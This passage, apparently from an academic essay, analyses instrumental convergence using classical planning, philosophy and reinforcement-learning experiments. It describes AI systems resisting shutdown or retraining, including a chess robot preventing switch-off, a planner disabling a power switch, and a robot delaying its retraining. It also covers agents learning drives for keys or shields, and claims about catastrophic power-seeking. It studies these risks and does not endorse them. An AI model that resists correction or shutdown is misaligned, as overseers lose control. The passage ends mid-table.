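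Permissions become widely shared preconditions for a different reason, which is that many actions require the same one. In one standard planning benchmark, an agent moves around a grid and uses keys to open locked locations. Every plan for anything behind a locked door requires getting through it, whether to fetch a box or to deliver one. Similarly, reading a file, sending a message and running a program on a company's network may all require the same login. Using a permission does not normally use it up. A login used for one task still works for the next, so one permission can support a long series of tasks that would each have cost money separately.

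A planner may have no way to obtain a permission, however many plans need it. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, separate out facts that some action requires but no action can add. If such a fact is missing at the start, a planner cannot make it a subgoal. If it is present at the start and some action can delete it, the planner has to keep it true until the last step that needs it, because it cannot be restored. In a model where nobody can grant access, a very high share of plans could therefore use access without the planner ever setting out to acquire it.

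Time is an exception to the pattern, because every real action takes time and so every plan with at least one action strictly requires it. Classical planning hides this because it treats actions as instantaneous and has no fact that represents the time remaining. Planners usually attach a number to each action for its duration and look for the plan with the lowest total. With a deadline, one could instead add "time remains" to the preconditions of every action. A planner can't add hours to the day, but it can save time by using a shorter plan or by doing some of the work before it receives its task.

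### Simmel on money and Rawls on primary goods

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1978) calls money the purest example of a tool in *The Philosophy of Money*, first published in 1900. Money has no purpose of its own, unlike a hammer, which suits some purposes better than others, so it can serve any purpose that somebody will accept payment for. Simmel thought this gave money a value beyond any particular purchase. In a passage reproduced in Waggish's *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money* (2017), a blog commentary on the book, he observes that the rich have influence through what they could do as well as what they do. He compares the many possible uses of a large fortune to an astral body surrounding it, and notes that the German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means the ability to do something.

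This resembles the difference between the number of methods that use a fact and what the fact makes possible. An organization that already has access can do two new tasks once it receives money, even if nobody ever asks for them. Simmel also describes how people come to want money for itself, with the miser as the extreme case, but money's large share in the example does not depend on this claim about human psychology.

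In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they will be or what they will want from life. They could not choose if they knew nothing about their own interests, so Rawls assumes that they want more of certain *primary goods*, which normally help a person whatever that person's plan of life turns out to be. These goods include rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Several resemble the facts above, since income and wealth correspond to money, and many rights and opportunities work like permissions.

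Rawls's claim, like Bostrom's, holds for most plans but not all. A monk with a vow of poverty has little use for a larger income, and Rawls answers that nobody has to accept more than they want. In planning, though, an agent may have given up something else to get the money, so declining it can still leave the agent worse off. Rawls later justified the list of primary goods by what people need as free and equal citizens. This moved his argument away from predicting what almost any plan of life would use, and that prediction is the part that resembles instrumental convergence.

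### What landmarks reveal about a goal

Planning researchers have also measured how widely steps are shared across goals, often for *goal recognition*, in which a program watches an agent act and tries to identify its goal from a list of candidates. Seeing the agent take a step that every candidate goal requires does not help the program choose among them. Pereira and colleagues therefore give each landmark a *uniqueness* value of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidate goals that have it as a landmark.

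In their example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. All three words need D on the table, so that fact has a uniqueness of 1/3. RED and BED both need E on D, which gets 1/2, and only RED needs R on E, which gets 1. The agent then takes E off A and puts it on D. For each word, the program adds up the uniqueness values of the landmarks reached so far and divides by the total for all of that word's landmarks. RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42, so the program guesses RED.

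A low uniqueness value means that many goals share the landmark, so one could look for convergent subgoals among the landmarks with the lowest values. That search should leave out facts that are true at the start, since a planner has no need to bring them about. These facts count as landmarks for every goal and so have the lowest uniqueness of all. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, show how they distort a simpler score, the percentage of a goal's landmarks that the agent has reached. If ten landmarks hold at the start, then before the agent has done anything, a goal with two further landmarks scores 10/12, or 83%, and a goal with ten further landmarks scores 50%. Recognition improved when Wilken and colleagues left these facts out.

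The measure also ignores a goal's use of a fact when only some of the methods for that goal need it. In the survey, clinic and app example, money is a landmark only for the clinic, and access is a landmark only for the app. Both would get a uniqueness of 1, the value for a fact that points to a single goal, although two thirds of all the methods need money. A program that relied on this value alone would infer that anyone raising money was opening a clinic.

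### How far plans for different goals run together

Another measure applies to stretches of a plan. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how long an agent can act before an observer can tell its goal. They call a sequence of actions *non-distinctive* if at least two goals each have an optimal plan that begins with it. The length of the longest such sequence is the *worst case distinctiveness* of the problem. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019) states the same measure in terms of action costs, for problems in which these differ.

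Their example is an airport with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights, on opposite sides of the hall. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn toward one of the gates, so the value is 4. To compute it, Keren and colleagues imagine two passengers, one for each gate, and count every step they take together as slightly less than a full step. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so each passenger still takes a shortest route, but they stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow.

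If obtaining each fact takes one action and carrying out a method takes one more, the value for the survey, clinic and app is 2, because the organization can obtain money and then access while an observer still cannot tell whether it is preparing a survey or an app. The clinic does not affect this result, since the definition requires only that two of the goals share the sequence of actions. A high value therefore does not show that a subgoal serves a wide range of goals.

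Keren and colleagues wanted to reduce the value so that airport staff could recognize a passenger's destination sooner. Adding a barrier that blocks a single move reduces it from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. The four shared steps were part of one of several equally short ways to walk, and passengers could reach either gate without them. Some of the overlap between plans for different goals may be similarly unnecessary and disappear after a small change in the surroundings. Their analysis also assumes that agents always follow optimal plans, so it is a poor guide to planners that use the first plan that works.

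### Preparing for a goal that has not arrived

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning*, consider a forest ranger who has to choose a campsite before knowing where the next fire will start. The ranger could camp at a *centroid*, a reachable state with the lowest average distance to the possible goals, or at a *minimum covering state*, a reachable state that minimizes the distance to the farthest goal. On 20 random maps with four possible fires each, moving from the starting position to a centroid cut the average distance to the fires by about 42%, and moving to a minimum covering state cut the distance to the farthest fire by about 47%.

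The ranger is in much the same position as Rawls's people, who must decide what to secure before they know what they want. In a later paper on stopping an opponent whose goal is unknown, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, allow some goals to matter more than others. Where *h*\*(*s*, *G*) is the cost of the cheapest plan from state *s* to goal *G* and *w*_G is the weight of that goal, the centroid minimizes

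(1/|𝒢|) Σ *w*_G · *h*\*(*s*, *G*),

with the sum taken over the set 𝒢 of possible goals. Their police patrol starts driving toward such a state before the police know whether a fugitive will leave by bus, train or plane. Once they have watched for long enough, they look for a landmark that all the remaining possibilities share and try to make it false before the fugitive stops needing it. Shared preconditions are thus useful to an agent's opponents as well as to the agent.

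Measuring distance gives a new answer to the puzzle about the organization that starts with nothing. If each step takes as many actions as before, every task is three actions away. No single fact makes a task possible, but obtaining money brings all three tasks to within two actions. Obtaining access brings the survey and the app to within two actions but leaves the clinic three away, for an average of 2.33. Obtaining a partner also gives an average of 2.33, although only two methods need a partner and five need access.

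Money is always at least as good a first acquisition as any other, whatever the mix of tasks, because it brings every task one action closer and no single fact can do more. Even if 80% of requests are for the app, the average distance is 2.0 after getting money and 2.1 after getting access. Yet in that case a planner that chose methods at random would need access twice as often as money. The results differ because the distance measure assumes that the planner will take the shortest plan from its current state, so once it has money, it builds the app with money and access.

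This comparison allows only one action of preparation, and it needs some such limit. Without one, the organization could finish the survey, the clinic and the app in advance. Pozanco and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that if all the goals can be true together, the centroid is simply a state in which they all are. Centroids are interesting when goals conflict, as they do for a ranger who can camp in only one place, or when preparation takes many actions. The definition ignores how many actions it takes to reach the centroid. If raising money took ten actions, the organization would do better to wait for a request and then, if it was for the survey or the app, use a method that needs no money.

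A centroid and the end of the longest shared stretch can be different states. Karpas (2022), in *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States*, shows this on a grid with five goals, where an agent can take five steps before its goal becomes clear, but those steps do not lead to the centroid. Nearly the same calculation finds both. Karpas again has several agents act together and then separate, one for each goal. Giving joint actions a slightly lower cost yields the longest shared stretch. If joint actions have zero cost, only the cost after separating counts, and the agents separate at a centroid. This method solved all 90 test problems for centroids, while a search through every reachable state solved 54.

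In *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search*, Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo (2024) work backwards from each goal separately, combine the distances, and check whether the agent can reach the best state they find. If even one goal is impossible, the sum of the distances is infinite everywhere and every reachable state counts as a centroid, so anyone using a wide range of goals must first remove the impossible ones for the measure to distinguish between states. As a possible use, they describe an agent that answers customers' requests and, when none is waiting, should gather information that most future requests are likely to need.

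## Whether convergence needs a drive

An agent that gathers information whenever no customer is waiting may look curious even if nobody built curiosity into it. For every convergent subgoal, we can ask whether agents need a built-in drive to pursue it. If agents sought money or access only because they had a drive for such things, a designer could prevent convergence by leaving the drive out, but this will not work if shared preconditions are enough to produce convergence.

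### What counts as a drive

The word "drive" comes from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play any more games, so by its own values it should try to prevent that. Omohundro adds that the argument doesn't depend on the particular goal or the system's design. He compares these tendencies to human drives but derives each of them from the system's goal.

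Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull that willpower may occasionally resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but we would not normally say that people have a drive to file their taxes.

Omohundro's definition covers when a tendency appears but not what keeps it going. What keeps it going matters here, so *drive* will mean a tendency to seek something that persists whether or not the current plan needs that thing. Someone who is raising money for a piano and then receives one as a gift will stop fundraising if the money was only a subgoal, but will continue if they have a drive for money. By this definition, Omohundro's chess robot may have no drive to stay on. If it could win more games by shutting down and letting a better machine take over,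 the argument about lost games would support shutting down.

### The argument

The case for convergence without drives has four steps:

1. Plans for many different goals share preconditions.
2. A planner turns the unmet preconditions of the steps it chooses into subgoals.
3. So planners with different goals will often produce the same subgoals.
4. Nothing in this assumes a standing desire for those means.

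The benchmark problems have few mandatory preconditions, so it would be rash to read step 1 as saying that every plan for every goal needs the same fact. The weaker claim that many plans for many goals need the same fact is enough for the argument. That claim is about the world, and studying planners can't settle it.

Step 2 is true of backward search by construction, and a forward planner's plans must meet the same preconditions. The step covers only unmet preconditions because a planner has no reason to get what it already has.

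Step 3 follows only with some probability. Suppose the organization's three possible tasks (running a survey, opening a clinic and building an app) each go to a separate planner that starts with nothing and picks a method at random. The clinic planner always needs money, the survey planner needs it two times in three and the app planner one time in three. The chance that at least two of them will set out to get money is 1 − (1/3 × 2/3), or about 78%, but the chance that all three will is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. So at least two planners in a group can be likely to converge even when the whole group is unlikely to.

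People most often get step 4 wrong. The Arbital article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the mistake with someone who reasons that because nobody can board an airplane without a ticket, everyone on board must enjoy buying tickets. The passengers bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer's utility function can mention only paperclips, and its best plan may still include acquiring resources. A separate term for resources might even get in the way, because the system would then lose the utility of those resources each time it turned them into paperclips.

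Chess programs show why the distinction affects predictions. They usually protect their pawns, since pawns help to win games, but they give one up when that improves the chance of checkmate. As Arbital points out, someone who thought they had a drive to protect pawns would not expect the sacrifice.

### A planner that never acts

A program that only writes plans can produce plans that converge. One user might ask it how to stage a concert and another how to start a newspaper, and both plans would include getting money. The program never receives or spends anything and does nothing between requests, so it has no other behavior for a drive to explain.

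The means in such a plan are the ones needed by whoever will carry it out. If the program writes a delivery plan for a robot, the robot has to keep running until it delivers the package, but someone can switch off the program's computer once it has sent the plan. If the plan has a later step such as "ask the planner for a new route", the planner's continued operation is also a precondition, for the same reason as the robot's.

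The plans in this case are only written down, so they harm nobody and show only that plans can resemble each other without a drive. But carrying out a plan does not require a drive for the means either. A simple program that takes the listed steps in order would try to get the money, which is a convergent subgoal, then pay for the hall and never seek money again.

### Whether the modeller put the sharing in

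Tasks can only share preconditions that the planner's model contains, and somebody chose the facts, actions and methods in that model. Suppose the modeller for the survey, clinic and app replaces "money" with "survey grant", "clinic grant" and "app grant". Every method still works, but the three tasks no longer share a need for money. If the modeller instead replaced money, staff and access with one fact called "resources", every method would need it. The modeller could therefore produce or remove convergence by renaming facts.

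The modeller also decides which subgoals can appear at all. A chess planner whose model covers only the board has no way to represent that the machine is on, so it can never adopt staying on as a subgoal. To adopt that subgoal, Omohundro's robot needs a model that includes itself and its switch. Arbital likewise observes that a system must understand that it is a program, and that it achieves more with more computing power, before it will see that power as useful.

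The best reply is that a model can be wrong. If the organization could spend the same bank balance on any of the three tasks, a model with three separate grants would wrongly predict that money held for a survey could not be used to open a clinic. If each donor had restricted its grant to one task, that prediction would be correct, and a model with a single fact called "money" would be wrong. One can therefore check whether two plans really share a precondition by asking whether a single acquisition would serve either of them. The catch-all fact "resources" fails this check, because staff cannot substitute for access.

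Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, explains such requirements using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is necessity relative to an end. Anyone who sets out to build a house needs bricks and beams, or something that does their job, but these materials don't make a house inevitable. Fourie applies this idea to AI systems, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them. If training rewards planning far ahead and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for its ends even though no designer asked for it.

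Fourie's account explains how a requirement can arise without anyone choosing it, but not how many ends have the same requirements. Its notion of necessity applies only to preconditions that no method can avoid. The reply also fails for models that nobody has compared with the world.

### Whether a goal is already a drive

A critic may accept all this and object that the planner still needs a drive toward its goal. Something has to start the planner, and a system that persistently works toward a goal seems to have a drive toward it. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by its actions, so on this view such a system has a drive from the start.

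This objection is partly right. The argument does need a goal, and if an agent works toward the same goal for years, "drive" is a reasonable word for its relation to that goal. But under the four steps, the agent doesn't need a separate drive for each of the means. This matters in practice because a subgoal depends on the goal above it. If someone asks the planner for a walk in the park instead of a concert, the plan won't include getting money, and nobody has to remove a desire for money from the planner first.

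Seeking a resource for the sake of a goal is hardest to distinguish from having a drive for it when the goal never ends. A system that must keep computing digits of pi will always have a use for more computers, so its search for them may look exactly like a drive. But the search still depends on the goal, because if someone told the system to stop after a million digits, it would have no further use for computers once it finished. A system with a drive for computers would keep acquiring them.

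Even the goal of a planner that only answers requests is not much like a drive. Fourie compares the ends of AI systems with the function of a bed. People make beds for sleeping in, but the wood has no tendency of its own toward sleep. A planner's goal can likewise be a user's input that disappears once the planner has printed the plan.

### From useful to pursued

The hardest objection is that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that need separate defenses, and that convergence gives reason to fear an existential catastrophe only if a third, much stronger claim also holds.

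| Claim | What it asserts | What shared preconditions contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations | Support wherever many plans lack the same fact, although one fact may be useless without others |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such means | Support for agents that choose plans needing those means and carry the plans out |
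| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity | No support without further assumptions about the goals and the available actions |

Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others for one, so an action's usefulness for one goal is weak evidence that an agent will take it.

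Planning can represent these scruples. Suppose the goal description contains both "piano at home" and "bank's money in the vault". A robbery would delete the second fact, so a backward planner rejects it, just as it rejected leaving the car overnight when that would have deleted the spare tire. Money is still a subgoal in this example, but the planner must find another way to get it, such as earning it. Thorstad's own case fits this, since Thorstad also hopes to receive a monthly salary.

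Arbital raises a related difficulty. A 20,000 dollar plane ticket would get a traveler to San Francisco, which is better than doing nothing, but the traveler will not buy it if someone else sells a ticket for 400. To show that agents will adopt a means, one has to show that they have no better option without it. The argument from shared preconditions is less exposed to this difficulty than an argument from usefulness, because it starts from the plans that agents choose. The traveler needs money for either ticket, though one costs 50 times as much. Agents are more likely to find a way around a narrow means than a broad one.

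The argument thus leads to a conditional version of Goal Pursuit: if an agent carries out a plan, it pursues whatever the plan requires that the agent lacks. Thorstad notes that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit treat AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, which they may not be. This argument doesn't need that assumption, because a planner that accepts the first workable plan still has to meet the plan's preconditions. It remains uncertain how many agents will choose plans that require the same things, which depends on their other goals and the alternatives open to them.

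The argument does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A plan to buy a piano requires enough money for the piano, but the four steps give the buyer no reason to collect more or to take it from anyone. To reach that conclusion, one would have to add that the goal itself demands enormous resources, or that the agent always gains from having more.

This is limited reassurance, because the four steps do not exclude harmful means. If the goal description contains only "piano at home" and the model includes robbery as an action, a planner looking for the shortest plan may well choose robbery. It needs no drive for money or ill will toward the bank to do so, because the problem it is solving leaves out the bank's losses. Omohundro makes the same point about systems that acquire resources without regard for whom they hurt.

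### How learning can turn a means into a drive

Convergence does not need drives, but an agent may still have them. Evolution gave humans several, and Arbital's example is curiosity. People often want to know things for no further purpose, while a system that cared only about paperclips would work out how much a piece of information would help it make them. Training can also give AI systems drives.

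The standard example is an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior by trial and error to earn more reward, to train an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, but collecting a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

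One reason Langosco and colleagues suggest is that keys gave the agent a more frequent signal than chests did and also correlated with reward during training. By the definition above, the agent had a drive for keys, since it sought keys it did not need for any remaining chest. But although keys were a precondition in the task, the agent may never have represented them as a subgoal in the planner's sense. Its network learned by trial and error, and the experiment does not show that it ever worked backward from a chest to a key.

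*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar case. Agents earned a point for each apple they collected, lost a point whenever a monster caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps or more had met situations without monsters during training, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

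In both experiments, the means had been useful throughout training, and nothing had taught the agent when to stop. This suggests that convergence can produce drives, the reverse of what Omohundro's word "drive" implies. If a system trains on many tasks and most of them require money, getting money will repeatedly precede success on otherwise different tasks. A widely shared precondition is therefore a good candidate for becoming a drive. Such a drive would be a result of convergence, so it could not be the original cause.

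In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how many counterexamples it takes to stop agents from overvaluing keys in a new version of the keys-and-chests task. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. With ordinary training, the agents kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of the mazes were of the second kind. In a simpler task, in which a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the mazes.

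Rare counterexamples have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. If the score for each maze lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the mazes penalize unnecessary key collecting, an agent that fails in all of those mazes loses at most 0.01 from its average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore never correct the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that seek out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. When they computed that best score exactly, their most flexible method worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was the rarer kind. But when the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. The rarer mazes had so few chests that the agent seldom achieved a high score there by chance,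 so its past results gave little evidence of how much better it could do.

Thorstad doubts that results from such simple agents carry over to language models, which have learned from text on nearly every subject. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive when only chests earn points. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fairly small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, could navigate grids one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

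In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent might have done so in about half. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt also explained what keys and doors were for, which may have drawn attention to the key. The model left the useless key alone in most runs without a door, so Thorstad's doubt is partly justified, but its knowledge of games did not completely remove the tendency to pick up useless keys.

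In the keys-and-chests and apple experiments, the reward was correct and the agents learned the wrong lesson from it. The reward can also be wrong because it includes a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that infer what people want from their choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A system that mistakes the second kind of person for the first will keep serving vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

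This confusion arises systematically in a common method of reward learning. People compare pairs of short clips of behavior and choose the one they prefer, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip. But people also consider how a clip ends, and prefer one that leaves the agent close to success. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, then with enough comparisons between single steps from the same state, the method learns the *value* of each state, which includes everything the state is likely to lead to, instead of its reward. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the two.

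They show how much damage a mixture can do with an example that has three states, which we might call waiting, rehearsing and performing. Suppose an orchestra that is waiting has a 1% chance at each step of moving to rehearsing. It can then keep rehearsing or give a concert, after which it has to wait again. The reward is −1 for rehearsing and 100 for a concert. The table gives the values relative to waiting, along with a learned reward made up of 97% true reward and 3% value.

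| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rehearsing | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Performing | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

An orchestra that gives a concert whenever it can needs an average of 102 steps per concert: 100 of waiting, one of rehearsing and one of performing. It earns a true reward of 99/102, or about 0.97, per step and a learned reward of about 1.0. Rehearsing forever earns a learned reward of 1.9 per step, so a system that maximizes the learned reward will never perform. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a share of value just above 2% is enough to produce that result.

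Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this three-state problem, but they expect similar trouble wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step toward it is easy to repeat. They cite an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

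The last example from Marklund and colleagues is hypothetical. Suppose people want an AI system to shut itself down, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step toward doing so. The system might then stay on to keep repeating those steps. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But by their own account the system stays on to collect the reward for the steps, so it is treating preparation for shutdown as an end and staying on as a means to it.

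## Which of the usual convergent subgoals are preconditions

A system has to be running to act, even when it is collecting reward for preparing to shut down, much as hiring a hall requires money. But Bostrom's list of convergent subgoals also includes items that no particular action requires. We can sort the list by asking whether a modeller could write each item as a fact that actions need, and whether any action in the model makes that fact true or false. Shared preconditions can explain the items that meet both conditions, and the others need a different explanation.

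### Resources and access

Resources and access are directly preconditions. "Budget available" is a precondition of hiring a hall, and paying for the hall deletes it. "Login granted" is a precondition of reading a company's files, and an administrator can add it. Neither fact is about the planner, so both can appear in any planner's plans, including plans that somebody else will carry out.

A resource is a precondition only if a step in the plan uses it, and the amount needed may be modest. Gallow (2023), in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. But if Sia has to buy the milk, its plan still requires a few dollars and a way into the store. Whether an agent would ever seek more than its plan uses is a separate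 question.

### Continued operation

Suppose a robot has to deliver a package and install a software update, and installing the update turns the robot off. The goal is {package delivered, update installed}. A modeller can describe the job with or without the fact "executor running", where the executor is whatever carries out the plan.

| | Model without the executor fact | Model with the executor fact |
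|---|---|---|
| Pick up the package | Needs "package in storeroom"; replaces it with "robot has package" | Also needs "executor running" |
| Deliver the package | Needs "robot has package"; replaces it with "package delivered" | Also needs "executor running" |
| Install the update | Needs nothing; adds "update installed" | Also needs "executor running", and deletes it |
| Number of three-step plans | 3 | 1 |

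In the first model the update can come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Two of these plans would fail in practice, because the robot would be off before it had delivered anything. In the second model the update has to come last. If a backward planner tries to make delivery the last step, both "update installed" and "executor running" must hold just before it. Installing the update would make the first true but the second false, so the planner rejects that step, as it rejected leaving the car overnight in the tire problem.

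The planner therefore keeps the robot on until it has delivered the package, and then turns it off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in nearly every scenario where a system's goal comes true, we should assume the system is still working at the time, but this robot is off when its goal comes true. The precondition applies only when an action begins, so the robot need not stay on between actions. If a technician could restart it, the update could come before the delivery, and the plan would depend on the technician instead.

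The example also illustrates the objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of its final goals taken together. Staying on helps this robot deliver the package, but a robot that stayed on forever could never install the update.

Neither model gives the robot a reason to resist people who want to turn it off, because both assume that nothing changes except through the planned actions. The modeller has to add outside interference explicitly. Suppose the staff turn everything off at six and the delivery will take until seven. The modeller could make "power stays on after six" a precondition of delivery and include actions that bring it about. The planner may then ask the staff to wait if that is one of the actions, but it will disable the switch if that is the only one. The precondition is the same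 in both cases, so whether meeting it does any harm depends on which other actions are in the model.

The executor fact concerns whoever carries out the plan, who may not be the planner. If either of two robots could do the job, the plan requires only that at least one of them keep running. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom suggests that we might tell agents apart by their final values instead of their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goal would then be a key part of surviving.

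### Goal preservation

Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental, in a sense, than survival, but it fits the planning definitions badly. In a STRIPS problem, actions change the state, and the goal *g* is not part of the state. It is used only to check whether a sequence of actions counts as a plan. No action can delete *g* or require it as a precondition, so no plan needs steps to preserve it.

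Research on story generation shows what a modeller would have to add. In Riedl and Young's *Narrative Planning* (2014), a program composes a plot as a plan whose steps are the characters' actions. The program's goal describes what must be true at the end of the story. The characters need not intend that outcome, but everything they do has to look motivated. *Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning* (2014) represents a character's intention as a fact in the state, which actions can add. For example, a king's order gives a knight the intention to do what the king wants. The knight may act only in pursuit of something the knight intends, so if the plot needs the knight's help, giving the knight that intention becomes one of the program's subgoals, which it can achieve by including the order.

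The same device works for a single agent at two different times. Suppose a robot makes a plan on Monday, and on Tuesday decides again what to do based on whatever goal it then has. The model must include the fact "robot aims to deliver" as a precondition of Tuesday's steps, and an action that deletes this fact, such as letting an engineer retrain the robot. Monday's planner will then put off the retraining until after the delivery, just as it put off the update. But if the robot simply works through Monday's list on Tuesday, no step depends on its goal, so retraining that leaves the list alone doesn't harm the plan.

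Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a paperclip maximizer deciding whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, so it would normally keep its goal. Häggström then imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, it would switch. This is a counterexample to a stronger argument. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes that argument, which holds that a system fixated on maximizing its utility function would never choose an action that it expected to alter that function.

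Gallow asks what Sia would do if its desires were random. In one example, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will certainly make it take the second prize. Sia may also care about whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes: the first prize with the old desires, the second prize with the old desires, and the second prize with the new ones. If the value of each outcome to Sia is an independent draw from the same distribution, each has a one-in-three chance of being the best. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three outcomes, so it will choose to keep them two times in three.

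Gallow finds no general bias of this kind toward survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. This is almost the reverse of the result from preconditions, where acquiring resources fits best and preserving goals fits badly. The results differ partly because the models leave out different things. A critic of the draft objects that none of Gallow's models contains an action like acquiring resources. STRIPS models can easily include such actions, but they don't include a change of goal unless the modeller adds one.

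### The timing problem

In these arguments for goal preservation, an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has before the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines instrumental rationality as means-rationality, and Southan and colleagues argue that the convergence thesis is about this kind. They claim that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because by the time it would fail, it no longer has the abandoned goal.

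*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. By the paper's argument, she has done nothing instrumentally irrational on either day. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so can be rational. The paper claims only that abandoning the goal is not irrational.

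The obvious objection is that Ronya makes her decision on Monday, when she still has the goal. A critic in the discussion raises this objection using a slightly simplified version of another case from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and knows that she won't finish without the goal. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that means-rationality does not forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal that one will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answers that neglecting a necessary means makes someone irrational, whether or not they still have the goal when they fail.

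The critic is right by the planning definitions. If "Marian aims to paint" is a precondition of the second day's work, a sequence of actions that omits the button cannot be carried out and is not a plan for a blue wall. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the definition of a plan holds *g* fixed and so assumes that the first day's goal is the standard for the second day, which is what Southan and colleagues question.

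Extending an example from Petr, another participant in the discussion, shows how much depends on the standard. An agent will make 10 paperclips today whatever it decides, and its goal gives it a point for each. It has nine more days after today. Tonight it can keep its goal and make 10 paperclips a day, switch to a goal that gives it a point per cake and make 10 cakes a day, or switch to an easy goal that gives it 20 points a day for doing nothing.

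| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Switch to the easy goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
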